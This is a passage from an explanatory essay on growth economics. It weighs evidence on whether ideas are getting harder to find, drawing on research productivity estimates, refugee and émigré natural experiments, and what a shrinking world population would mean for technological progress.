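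Modelers give roughly this answer to the China objection. Kremer accepts that differences in institutions may explain most of the variation in research over short periods, or between countries that share ideas. But a larger population still produces more inventions in the long run, provided that institutions do not get systematically worse as population grows. The theory therefore implies that the connected peoples of Europe and Asia were more likely to industrialize early than the smaller population of the Americas. Crafts has suggested that Britain may have industrialized before the others simply through luck.

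The reply is fair, but it leaves the theory with only one industrial revolution to explain. Other countries copied Britain's, so nobody can observe how long they would have taken on their own. Kremer's proviso is also open to doubt. Mokyr and Voth note that the rule of law, one of the most reliable correlates of growth, tends to be weaker in larger countries. Mokyr's account suggests a way around this, because Europe's thinkers formed one large community while living in many smaller states. Mokyr and Voth add that even if larger populations did progress faster, the reason could be that they trade and specialize more, rather than invent more.

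### How the demographic transition ended the acceleration

The fall in death rates and then birth rates, which demographers call the demographic transition, broke the link from output to people. Its effect follows from the idea equation. Write g for the growth rate of A, and n for the growth rate of population, and suppose that the share of people doing research is constant. Since g = θ R^λ A^(−β), the rules for growth rates give

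growth of g = λn − βg.

More researchers speed progress up, and the rising difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. In the Malthusian economy n is not free to take any value. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so n = g/(1−α), and

growth of g = (λ/(1−α) − β) × g.

If the bracket is positive, the rate of technological progress, g, grows at a percentage rate proportional to its own level. This equation has the same form as Kremer's population equation, and g reaches infinity at a finite date. After the transition, higher income no longer produces more people, and population growth, n, depends on how many children people want. If n is constant, g settles at the semi-endogenous rate, λn/β, and technology grows exponentially.

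With Jones's λ and β, a land share of one third, and technology that initially improves by 0.2% a year, the two cases develop as follows.

| Years from the start | Growth of technology if output still produces people (% a year) | Growth of technology if population grows at 1% (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 250 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| 280 | 10 | 0.84 |
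| 500 | – | 1.3 |

The two paths are hard to tell apart for two centuries. Growth then becomes infinite in year 286 on the first path and approaches 1.5% a year on the second. The first path requires population to grow three times as fast as technology, at 4.8% a year after 250 years and 30% after 280. Historical birth rates have peaked at about 5% of the population a year, so human biology would have stopped the acceleration soon after year 250 even if parents had kept wanting large families.

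The transition came well before that limit. Jones's model explains why a transition should happen but predicts its timing poorly. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, whereas his simulation puts the peak around 2025 and has population level off at more than 25 billion. Parents in the model therefore respond to rising income too late. If β is 1 instead of 1/2, income rises more slowly, births fall later still, and the simulated population passes 250 billion.

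Galor writes in *The Demographic Transition and the Emergence of Sustained Economic Growth* that slower population growth let economies turn a larger share of their progress into income per person, because they had fewer additional people to spread it over. But a lower population growth rate, n, also lowers λn/β, the rate at which technology can keep growing in the long run. This did not slow growth in rich countries in the twentieth century, partly because they kept moving a larger share of their workers into research.

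## American research since the 1930s

In Romer's 1990 model, a larger research force makes technology grow faster indefinitely. Rich countries moved many workers into research during the twentieth century, which made it possible to test this prediction. Jones argued in 1995 that the evidence contradicts it, because the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, while total factor productivity was growing no faster. With β = 0 and λ = 1, productivity growth should have risen fivefold too. Duplicated work cannot explain the gap, because even at λ = 0.5 growth should have more than doubled.

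Ha and Howitt (2006), who criticize Jones's own theory, nevertheless write in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* that the figures "effectively refuted" the first generation of models. The dispute since then has been about what should replace them. Jones concluded that ideas get harder to find, so β is above zero. Ha and Howitt keep β at zero and argue that research has spread over more and more products.

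### How many researchers the money could hire

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues extended the comparison back to the 1930s and applied it to single products. The *American Economic Review* published a revised version in 2020.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort from spending instead of counting researchers. For the whole economy, it uses investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly R&D but also includes software, music, books and films. It divides this investment by the average yearly earnings of men with at least four years of college. If a laboratory spends $10 million and such a graduate earns $100,000, the laboratory has 100 effective researchers, even if some of the money went on microscopes.

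Dividing research spending by wages is important because wages rise with technology. Even with a constant number of researchers, spending on them would rise faster than prices. Anyone who corrected only for inflation would see research increase without faster growth, and would conclude that ideas were getting harder to find even if β were zero.

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the number of effective researchers in the United States increased 23-fold while productivity growth fell somewhat. Growth per effective researcher, which Bloom and colleagues call research productivity, therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5.1% a year. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 or 14 years to keep growth constant.

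This rate of decline gives an estimate of β. With λ = 1, dividing both sides of the idea production function by R gives

research productivity = θ A^(−β).

By the rule for exponents, research productivity falls β times as fast as A rises, so

β = decline in research productivity / growth of A.

Productivity grew at about 1.5% a year, so β is 5.1/1.5 = 3.4. The published version has 3.1.

### Chips, crops and cancer

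Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35% a year. It held for over four decades from 1971, but according to Bloom and colleagues, each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If β were zero, the growth rate of chip density would have risen 18-fold.

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, at 6.8% a year, because chip technology advanced so quickly. Density grew about 35% a year, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, and each doubling of density raises the research effort needed for the next by only about 14%. Density doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and those increases in effort compound to a factor of about 18.

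The estimate does not depend much on whose research counts. Bloom and colleagues added up spending by 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, using patents to judge how much of each company's research concerned semiconductors. Effort rose 8-fold by their narrowest measure of the whole industry and 26-fold by their broadest, so β lies between 0.14 and 0.22. Kressel, a contributor to an OECD volume, raises another objection. Much chip research aims to save energy instead of shrinking transistors, so counting all of it exaggerates the effort behind each doubling.

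The low β for chips is also hard to compare with the β for the economy, because β depends on the unit of measurement. If a chip's usefulness rises only with the square root of its number of transistors, useful technology grows half as fast as density and β doubles to 0.4. These figures therefore don't show that chip research is fifteen times easier to sustain than research in general.

| Case | Period | Increase in research effort | Research productivity (% a year) | β if λ = 1 |
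|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930s–2000s | × 23 | −5.1 | 3.4 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | × 18 | −6.8 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | × 23 | −9.9 | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | × 5.3 | −6.2 | 4.5 |
| Cotton yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | × 10.6 | −3.4 | 2.5 |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | × 1.7 | +1.3 | −0.9 |
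| Sales of listed firms | Three decades | × 3.8 | −11.1 | 1.1 |

The farm results depend more on how research is defined. Counting research on pesticides and herbicides as well as seeds lowers β for corn from 7.2 to 4.5 and makes it negative for cotton, which would mean that ideas in cotton farming had become easier to find.

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues compare years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of published clinical trials. In the mid-1980s, each breast cancer trial was associated with about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was less than one. But the ratio had risen in the decade before the mid-1980s, so research in a field can become easier for a while before it gets harder. They don't calculate β for medicine because life expectancy rises by a steady number of years per decade, not by a steady percentage.

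The firms are a broader sample than the case studies, and research productivity was roughly constant in fewer than 5% of them. However, their sales growth is a worse measure of ideas, because it slows as companies mature and their markets fill up, whether or not their research is becoming less productive.

### Research spread over more products

Suppose 1,000 researchers improve 100 products, with ten working on each. The population doubles, and so does the number of researchers. But more people also start more businesses, so there are now 200 products. Each still has ten researchers and improves no faster than before. If Q is the number of products, the idea production function becomes

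growth of A = θ (R/Q)^λ.

If Q grows in proportion to population, R/Q depends only on the share of people or resources in research. Economists call these models Schumpeterian, after Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as new products driving out old ones. As in Romer's model, β is zero, so growth can continue without a growing population. But the number of products must grow in exact proportion to population, a condition Jones had criticized.

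Ha and Howitt make the strongest case for the Schumpeterian models, using the slowdown in the growth of research effort after the early 1950s. The number of researchers kept rising, but its annual growth rate fell to less than a third of what it had been, both in the United States and in the five largest rich economies together. In the semi-endogenous model, productivity growth should eventually have fallen in the same proportion, but it did not fall dramatically. Meanwhile, R&D spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of American output from 1957 to 2000. The Schumpeterian models predict steady growth when this share is steady.

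A defender of Jones can reply that growth takes time to respond, and that it responds more slowly when β is smaller. Suppose productivity is growing at 1.5% a year when slower growth in the number of researchers lowers the sustainable rate to 0.5%. By Jones's formula, the first half of the decline would take about 19 years if β is 3 and about 115 years if β is 0.5. The evidence up to 2000 therefore fits poorly with a β near 3 but would be consistent with a small one.

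### Tests of the two theories

Ha and Howitt also ran two formal tests. The first looks for cointegration, which means that two series may both drift upward but a fixed combination of them always returns to the same level. Under the Schumpeterian theory, R&D spending and output should be cointegrated, in fixed proportion, while under the semi-endogenous theory, the level of productivity and research effort should be. They found strong evidence for the Schumpeterian relationship and none for the semi-endogenous one.

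In the second test, they estimated both models on part of the data and used them to forecast the rest. The semi-endogenous model did much worse because it kept predicting a fall in productivity growth that did not happen. When they fitted the models to the whole period, though, the Schumpeterian one tracked productivity only slightly better.

Other studies they cite support the same conclusion. Marios Zachariadis found that American industries that spent a larger share of their output on R&D had more patents and faster productivity growth between 1963 and 1988. Christopher Laincz and Pietro Peretto found evidence consistent with a stable number of R&D staff per business establishment, which they use as a stand-in for researchers per product. Hulya Ulku estimated the effect of existing knowledge on new knowledge in 41 countries and got almost exactly the value corresponding to β = 0.

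Later data fit Jones's model better. Ha and Howitt's spending figures stop in 2000, during a productivity boom. According to Jones, American research employment grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 but only 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018, and productivity growth has been slower since about 2003. The slowdown that his model wrongly predicted for the late twentieth century may therefore have arrived late. This is weak confirmation, because productivity growth may have slowed for other reasons.

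The Schumpeterian result also depends on whether one uses R&D's share of workers or its share of spending. Jones (2002) reports that the share of American workers in R&D rose threefold between 1950 and 1993, to over 0.75%. If that share determines growth, growth should have risen, but it did not. The spending share is steadier partly because Ha and Howitt's series starts in 1957.

The case studies are the most direct test because they measure research productivity within single products. If research productivity only seems to fall because the number of products grows, it should be constant for each product. But in the chip industry, research effort on what looks like one product rose 18-fold while the product improved no faster. A Schumpeterian could answer that "chips" are many products, but would then need a way to count them that does not depend on the theory.

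Bloom and colleagues acknowledge one remaining objection to their argument. Improving existing products might get harder while inventing new kinds does not, and all the additional researchers might have worked on improvements. They consider this unlikely because they know of no model in which population growth leaves the number of people inventing new kinds of product unchanged.

### Are the added researchers as good?

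If the best people become researchers first, those who join later may be less able. Research effort then grows more slowly than the number of researchers, so counting researchers overstates how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

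Ekerdt and Wu infer researchers' ability from earnings. In surveys that follow the same graduates over time, people who leave research for other work earn less than researchers who stay. If those who leave are the ones who had come close to choosing another career, the marginal researcher is less able than the average one. They combine this with the growing spread of earnings since 1960 in a model of who goes to college and who becomes a researcher. Most of the decline in ability came from the expansion of college education. A falling share of graduates became researchers, which slightly offset the decline.

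This decline should stop once the share of workers in research stops rising, so it should not count as part of β. Ekerdt and Wu find that excluding the decline makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. If the same correction applied in full to Bloom and colleagues' published estimate, β would fall from 3.1 to about 1.7.

The full correction is probably too large for that estimate, because less able researchers earn less and so already count for less in research spending. But Bloom and colleagues divide that spending by the average earnings of graduates. If college expansion has also lowered the average graduate's ability, dividing by their earnings hides some of the decline in researchers' ability. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they divided by output per person instead, which suggests that correcting for the hidden part would not remove the trend.

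Other errors could make the estimate of β too high or too low. Jones suspects that official figures miss much research, such as the work of starting a new kind of company, and it is unclear how much Chinese, German or Japanese research to count. Productivity can also rise without new ideas. It has grown by 1.3 percentage points a year since the 1950s, and Jones attributes perhaps 0.3 of those points to better use of existing resources, mainly because less discrimination let more talented people into jobs that suited them. If ideas grew more slowly than productivity, the true β is higher than the estimate.

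### More patents per dollar

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object to any estimate of β based on economic growth. The method assumes that faster growth of ideas always raises output growth by the same amount. But regulation or weaker competition could slow output growth even if inventors were as productive as ever.

Fort and colleagues therefore study the two steps separately, using patents as a measure of ideas. They match patents to nearly all American firms with employees from 1977 onward. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose over the period. Earlier studies had found a decline, and Fort and colleagues find one too when they look only at publicly traded firms, but those firms' share of patents was shrinking. Manufacturers' share of "breakthrough" patents, those that differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones,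 fell from 73% to 12%.

They also estimate how a firm's patents change when it spends more on R&D. Doubling R&D was associated with about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the 2010s. The link between patents and faster growth in sales per worker has not weakened, but the part of firms' growth that patents do not explain has declined.

These findings are less of a contradiction than the title suggests, because the two groups define an idea differently. Bloom and colleagues define it as a constant percentage improvement in productivity, and say a more accurate title for their work might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" If each patent instead adds a constant amount to the stock of ideas, patents per researcher are proportional to A^(1−β), so they rise whenever β is below 1. Rising patents per dollar would count against a β of 3 but not against the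 semi-endogenous theory.

Much also depends on whether a patent represents as much progress as it did in 1977. Citations per R&D dollar rose too, which suggests that the additional patents are not all trivial. But firms keep many inventions secret, and Fort and colleagues accept that these could matter more for growth and be getting harder to find. Some of the unexplained decline in growth might also come from firms learning less from one another's ideas. In the model, that would be a decline in the benefits of nonrivalry, not an outside obstacle such as regulation.

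### Why λ and β are hard to separate

All the values of β in the table assume λ = 1. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, some of the extra effort was wasted, and a smaller β is enough to explain why growth did not rise. With λ = 0.5, the same figures for the American economy give a β of about 2 instead of 3.4. Bloom and colleagues chose λ = 1 partly because economists do not agree on any other value, and partly because duplication may matter less when research expands gradually.

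Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, calculate a correlation of 0.974 between American productivity and research effort. When the two rise so closely together, statistical methods cannot distinguish whether crowding (λ) or difficulty (β) is holding growth back. For estimating λ and β separately, the number of useful observations is multiplied by 1 − 0.974², so 67 years of data provide about three. More years of data would help only if productivity and research effort stopped moving together.

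Their own estimates from these data are 1.33 for λ (standard error 0.82) and 5.42 for β (standard error 2.51). The ranges these imply include most of the values that economists have proposed. If λ is positive, the ratio λ/β is much more certain, at 0.25 (standard error 0.06). The corresponding ratio from Bloom and colleagues' published estimate is 0.32.

The ratio alone determines long-run growth for a given growth in the number of researchers, and the eventual gain from a one-time increase. If people or programs made the research force ten times as large, technology would end up 1.8 times as advanced with a ratio of 0.25, 2.1 times with 0.32, and 3.9 times with Ekerdt and Wu's full correction. The separate values matter for speed, because λ determines how much faster technology advances in the first years after the increase.

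Erdil and colleagues also cannot rule out that λ is zero, meaning that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. If that were true, a relationship as strong as the one in the data would still appear about 13% of the time. Few economists believe that research is useless, and much other evidence indicates that it raises productivity. But the case for a β near 3 relies on that evidence, because the American totals alone are only weak evidence that more researchers produced more growth.

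Erdil and colleagues had more success with a chess program, because its developers' effort and its performance did not rise so closely together. For people, the most informative cases are when the number of researchers or workers changed suddenly, before the stock of ideas had time to respond.

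## Sudden arrivals of workers and scientists

Wars and political collapses have sometimes added workers or scientists within a few years. AI researchers could arrive at least as fast if companies chose to add them, so these episodes are a closer comparison than ordinary population growth.

### The expellees in West Germany

At the end of the Second World War, about 12 million ethnic Germans fled or were expelled from Eastern Europe. By 1950 about 8 million of them lived in West Germany, whose population was 20% larger than in 1939 despite wartime deaths. Peters (2022), in *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, used their arrival to test whether a larger population makes an economy more productive.

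The test is possible because the American and British military governments, not the refugees themselves, chose which counties the refugees would live in, mainly by where there was housing. Bombing had damaged almost a quarter of all homes, and far more in many cities, so they sent refugees mainly to the countryside. Some counties received hardly anyone, while others almost doubled in population. The refugees were much like the locals in age and schooling.

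Rural counties were poorer to begin with and might have caught up anyway. Peters therefore compared about 500 counties, controlling for their state, war damage, pre-war income and population density, and distance from the new East German border. As a check, he used only the differences in refugee numbers that came from counties' distance to the refugees' old homes, since closer counties took in more refugees.

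Counties where the refugee share of the 1950 population was 10 percentage points higher had seen their populations grow by about 13% more since 1939. Their output per head was no higher in 1950 but was 5–6% higher by 1961. Manufacturing's share of jobs rose by about 2.5 percentage points, and more factories opened. An American official in Bavaria explained in 1949 that refugees could not move to industrial jobs, so "such jobs must go to them".

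Peters explains these results with a model in which a larger workforce makes it profitable to start more firms, each with a new product. If N is the number of products in a county and H is its manufacturing workforce, then

N this year = constant × H × (N last year)^0.71.

Existing products make new ones cheaper to develop, so the effect of a larger workforce builds up. Manufacturing productivity rises with N^0.25. Doubling the workforce therefore raises productivity by 19% at first and by about 81% in the long run. In the idea production function, this corresponds to a ratio λ/β of 0.86, roughly three times the ratio from American research data. Peters does not estimate λ, though. His equation assumes that twice as many workers create twice as many products from the same starting point, which amounts to λ = 1. (He uses the letter λ for the exponent 0.71, which plays the role of 1 − β.)

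For West Germany as a whole, the model implies that the refugees lowered income per person by about 3% at first, mainly because more people shared the same farmland. The effect then turned positive, reaching about 8% by 1961 and eventually 12%. These national figures depend heavily on the model, because comparing counties cannot reveal effects that were the same in all of them.

### A dispute about "per capita"

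Ciccone and Nimczik (2024), in a comment on the article also called *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, point out that Peters's income figures measure different things in 1950 and 1961. For 1950 he divides firms' sales by the number of residents, but for 1961 he divides output by the "economic population", a German statistic that adds twice the net inflow of commuters to the number of residents. When Ciccone and Nimczik divide 1961 output by residents, the effect of the refugees is mostly insignificant. But output per worker in 1961 was 6–8% higher for every additional 10 percentage points in the refugee share. Peters (2024), in *Update regarding data source*, replied that he had wanted to measure output per worker, and that his results hardly change with the new data.

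The refugees do seem to have raised productivity, but the evidence that the effect grew over time is weaker than it first appeared. Ciccone and Nimczik use sales per resident for both years and find little statistical difference between the effects in 1950 and 1961. If ideas were accumulating, one would expect the effect to build up slowly. Peters had already re-estimated his model without the 1950 figures and found similar parameters. His geographic check also stops being significant if distance from the East German border can have a different effect in Bavaria than elsewhere.

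Another comparison suggests that the gains lasted. The American occupation zone admitted refugees, while the neighboring French zone restricted their entry. Ciccone and Nimczik (2022), in *The Long-Run Effects of Immigration*, compared the two sides of the former border between the zones. Population density had not differed significantly before the war, but in 2020 the American side was still more densely populated. They estimate that the arrival of refugees raised income per person on the American side by around 13% and hourly wages by around 10%.

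### More ideas or a larger market

The refugees probably did not raise productivity by bringing scientific knowledge. Only about 2% of the older refugees had been to college, about the same share as among locals. They mainly added workers and customers. In Peters's model, this leads to new products, which are a kind of idea. But a larger town also lets firms specialize and find suitable workers more easily, which raises productivity even if nobody invents anything. AI programs that only did research would not have this second effect, except to the extent that their owners spent the income the programs generated.

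Comparing counties can also misstate the effect of ideas. Peters notes that if ideas spread to other counties, the comparison understates their total effect, because the counties without refugees benefit too. If firms moved to where the refugees were, the comparison overstates the effect. The official in Bavaria described well-known companies that wanted to re-establish themselves there, which sounds more like firms moving than invention.

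### Chemists who fled the Nazis

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. Of 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria, 93 had lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of these continued their careers in the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (2013; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014), Moser, Voena and Waldinger asked whether American inventors patented more in the fields where these émigrés worked.

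"German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention" compares 166 chemical patent classes in which German or Austrian academics held American patents. The émigrés had patents in 60 of these classes, and the other 106 served as a comparison. This helps rule out the possibility that every field in which German chemists were active was about to boom. The patent counts exclude the émigrés' own patents.

| Average per class and year | 1920–1932 | 1933–1970 |
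|---|---|---|
| Patents by Americans, émigré fields | 149 | 287 |
| Patents by Americans, other fields | 218 | 249 |
| Inventors new to the field, émigré fields | 116 | 179 |
| Inventors new to the field, other fields | 175 | 163 |

Moser and colleagues attribute about 75 additional patents per class per year to the émigrés, a 31% increase, after adjusting for factors such as the age of each field and foreign patenting. The gap between the two groups of fields was close to zero before 1933 and widest in the 1950s and early 1960s.

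The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to take off anyway. To address this, Moser and colleagues looked at the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could not have had American prospects in mind. This raised the estimate to 71%, possibly because antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. DuPont, for example, rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. But the estimates shrink and become less precise if each field is allowed its own pre-1933 trend.

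Taken literally, 75 patents in each of 60 classes come to about 4,500 a year, while the émigrés' own patents never rose much above 10 a year. Even if some patents belong to several classes, this seems too large an effect for 26 people. Part of it may be due to the many younger German chemists who also emigrated and worked in the same fields.

The increase in patenting came from inventors new to the émigré fields. About 35% more inventors entered these fields than otherwise would have, and three quarters of the additional entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Some of them might otherwise have invented things outside chemistry, so total American invention may have risen by less than invention in these fields did. Established American inventors did not become more productive, and those with more of their patents in émigré fields were, if anything, slightly less likely to patent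 after 1933.

The émigrés may have spread their knowledge through their collaborators. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré produced 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterward, mostly in the émigrés' fields. People who shared patents with these collaborators also began patenting much more. This evidence is only suggestive, because the émigrés may have chosen partners who would have been productive anyway.

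### Soviet mathematicians after 1992

The Soviet Union had largely cut its mathematicians off from the West, and they specialized in different problems. In the late 1980s they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of them emigrated, including 336 to the United States. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), measured how closely the earlier work of 29,392 American mathematicians matched Soviet specialties, then compared those who faced more competition with those who faced less.

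After 1992, an American whose fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose fields had no correlation with it. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. Few Americans' fields matched the Soviet pattern that closely, so the average loss was much smaller.

Americans in the most Soviet-like fields also wrote fewer highly cited papers, but those who worked with an émigré wrote about as many as before. Young mathematicians in these fields became much more likely to stop publishing. The losses were at least as large after 2000 as in the 1990s, probably because academics who leave research rarely return.

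The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the papers that Americans no longer wrote, and Borjas and Doran find no evidence that total output grew much. The émigrés were four times as productive as the average American, but there were so few of them that they would have raised the total by only about 5% even if the Americans had written as many papers as before. An increase that small would be hard to detect.

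The newcomers brought new knowledge. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet visitor about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such questions. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. But support for research did not grow. Federal funding for university mathematics, adjusted for inflation, fell slightly during the 1990s. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all refused. In 1991, 12% of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed.

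### Room for newcomers, and the value of λ

Both studies of scientists found that established researchers gained little or nothing from the new arrivals, but they differ on whether the field grew. Moser and colleagues note that émigré chemists often entered fields where American research had been weak, and many new inventors followed them. The number of patents is also not fixed, whereas mathematicians needed university posts, journal space and their colleagues' attention, none of which grew in proportion to the number of mathematicians.

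λ describes the effect of additional researchers, and a mathematician who takes the only available post replaces another. If R did not grow, constant output is not evidence about λ, so we cannot conclude that λ was high in chemistry and close to zero in mathematics. Counting papers makes this worse, because if journals print the same number of articles, the count stays the same even if the articles get better.

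The chemistry figures are somewhat more informative. If 35% more entrants meant 35% more research effort, a 31% increase in patents would put λ at about 0.9, which would imply little duplicated work. However, a promising discovery attracts inventors and also makes patenting easier, so this estimate doesn't isolate the effect of adding researchers. Patent counts can also grow faster than knowledge, although the increase was similar when Moser and colleagues gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited.

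The departures from Germany also test λ. If researchers get in one another's way, those who stay should become more productive when others leave. With λ = 0.5, losing the dismissed 17% of chemists should have made the rest about 10% more productive. Fabian Waldinger, one of Moser's coauthors, found no significant effect on the publications of scientists who stayed in Germany, though doctoral students in mathematics did worse without their dismissed professors. The lack of a significant effect on publications is consistent with a λ near 1, but it could also mean that the benefit of less crowding roughly offset the loss of good colleagues.

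All these scientists were already doing research before they moved, so their migration added to American research without adding much to the world's. It mainly gave the scientists different colleagues and equipment, and gave other people access to their knowledge. New AI researchers would add to the world total, but many copies of one program would lack the separate training that made the émigrés valuable.

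## A world whose population stops growing

If the number of researchers stops growing, the semi-endogenous model predicts that technological growth falls toward zero. World population is still growing by 0.83% a year, but demographers expect it to peak this century. If people continue to do the research, growth in rich countries should slow. This may happen well before population peaks, because most of these countries' recent growth came from sources that cannot last.

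### Sources of American growth since 1950

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1950. Jones roughly divides this growth among its sources.

| Source | Contribution (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 |
| More of the population in jobs | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 |
| A rising share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

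Population growth supplied only 15–20% of the total, even though it is the sole source of growth in the model's long run. The other sources raise the level of income, so they add to growth only while they keep rising. They rose for decades, but each has a ceiling. Schooling has stopped rising for Americans born after the 1970s. The share of the population with jobs went from 55% to 62% as women entered the workforce, but neither that share nor the share of people in research can pass 100%. Better allocation of workers stops adding to growth once everyone has the job that suits them best.

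That leaves the 0.3 percentage points of annual income growth that come from population growth. Income doubles in 35 years at 2% a year, but takes about 230 years at 0.3%. Even this slow growth requires the number of workers to grow at 1% a year, which is faster than world population is growing now.

The split between population and the research share is the least certain part of the accounting. Jones estimates that new ideas contributed about one percentage point. He then assumes that λσ/β is one third, which gives population its 0.3 points, and assigns the rest to the research share. With the full correction for researchers' ability that Ekerdt and Wu's work suggests, λσ/β would be about 0.6. Population growth would then have contributed 0.6 points, and long-run growth would be 0.6% a year, still less than a third of the rate Americans are used to.

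The slowdown would also be gradual. If the research share stopped rising today, the growth of ideas would eventually fall from 1% to 0.33% a year, but by Jones's formula the first half of that fall would take 29 years. The slowdown may already have begun. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, research employment grew by 4.1% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.8% from 2003 to 2018. This decline in growth almost disappears when China and Russia are included, but Jones notes that some Chinese research may have been aimed at catching up with existing technology.

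### When population will peak

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance that world population peaks this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. According to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, the UN's central projection is that population reaches about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. In these figures, women have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, or somewhat more where many children die young. Population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below that level, because the large generations born earlier are still having children.

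The peak could come much sooner. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate that population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to IntelliNews's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They found that the country-specific trend in fertility was downward in 219 of the 236 countries they examined and had not leveled off in any. One reason the United Nations projects a later peak is that it expects birth rates to recover somewhat in countries whose populations have already peaked, as AEI's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Think* explains. Rates can fall a long way before any recovery. South Korea's fertility rate dropped from 4.5 in 1970 to 0.75 in 2024, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*.

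Few population projections go past 2100. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from the research institute IIASA, summarizes one by IIASA's Samir KC that runs to 2300. In its central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman and population falls by 58% between 2100 and 2300, or about 0.4% a year, to 4.2 billion. The other scenarios range from 1 billion people to more than 15 billion, so the figure for 2300 depends mostly on the assumed fertility rate.

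### What a shrinking research force can still discover

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what happens to technology if population keeps falling. Suppose the number of researchers shrinks at a rate η, and let g be the growth rate of ideas when the decline begins. Measure A so that it starts at 1, and take λ = 1. The idea production function becomes

growth of A = g e^(−ηt) A^(−β)

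where e^(−ηt) is the fraction of the original research force that remains after t years. By the rule for exponents, A^β grows β times as fast as A. Multiplying that growth rate by A^β gives its change per year:

change in A^β per year = βg e^(−ηt).

A has dropped out of the right side, so we can simply add up the changes from the start until year t:

A^β = 1 + (βg/η)(1 − e^(−ηt)).

As the years pass, e^(−ηt) shrinks to nothing, and A approaches

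(1 + βg/η)^(1/β).

With β = 3 and both g and η at 1%, this is the cube root of 4, or 1.59. Technology ends up 59% above its starting level and never gets any further. Half of that gain arrives in the first 49 years. (Jones's article gives at least 85 years, which corresponds to a decline of 0.5% a year instead of 1%.)

The limit exists because a research force that shrinks by 1% a year will do only a finite amount of research, equal to what the original force would do in 100 years if it stayed the same size. A research force of constant size would therefore reach the same 59% after a century and then continue past it, ever more slowly but without a limit. In this model, a shrinking population is a much bigger problem than a small one.

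The table gives the final level of technology as a multiple of its starting level, if ideas initially grow at 1% a year.

| Decline in researchers (% a year) | β = 3 | β = 1 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

These multiples are probably too high for a decline that starts late this century, because the growth of ideas may have slowed by then. If that growth has fallen to 0.33% a year, a research force that shrinks by 1% a year adds only 26% to technology in total. If the research force shrinks by 0.4% a year, the rate in IIASA's central scenario, it adds about 50%.

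Technology also levels off under fully endogenous growth (last column of the table). The growth rate of ideas falls as the number of researchers falls, and technology approaches a ceiling of e^(g/η) times its starting level, which is higher than the ceiling in the semi-endogenous case.

The Schumpeterian models, in which growth depends on the number of researchers per product, could be a real exception. If the number of products fell as fast as the population, each remaining product would keep the same number of researchers and improve at the same rate, though people would have less variety. But products don't disappear just because there are fewer people to buy them, and if companies kept trying to improve all the existing ones, each would have fewer and fewer researchers.

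Income also would not keep growing just because fewer people share the existing buildings and equipment. Jones points out that capital wears out at 3–5% a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1% a year at most, so the capital inherited from a larger population would wear out faster than the population shrinks.

### Researchers the world has missed

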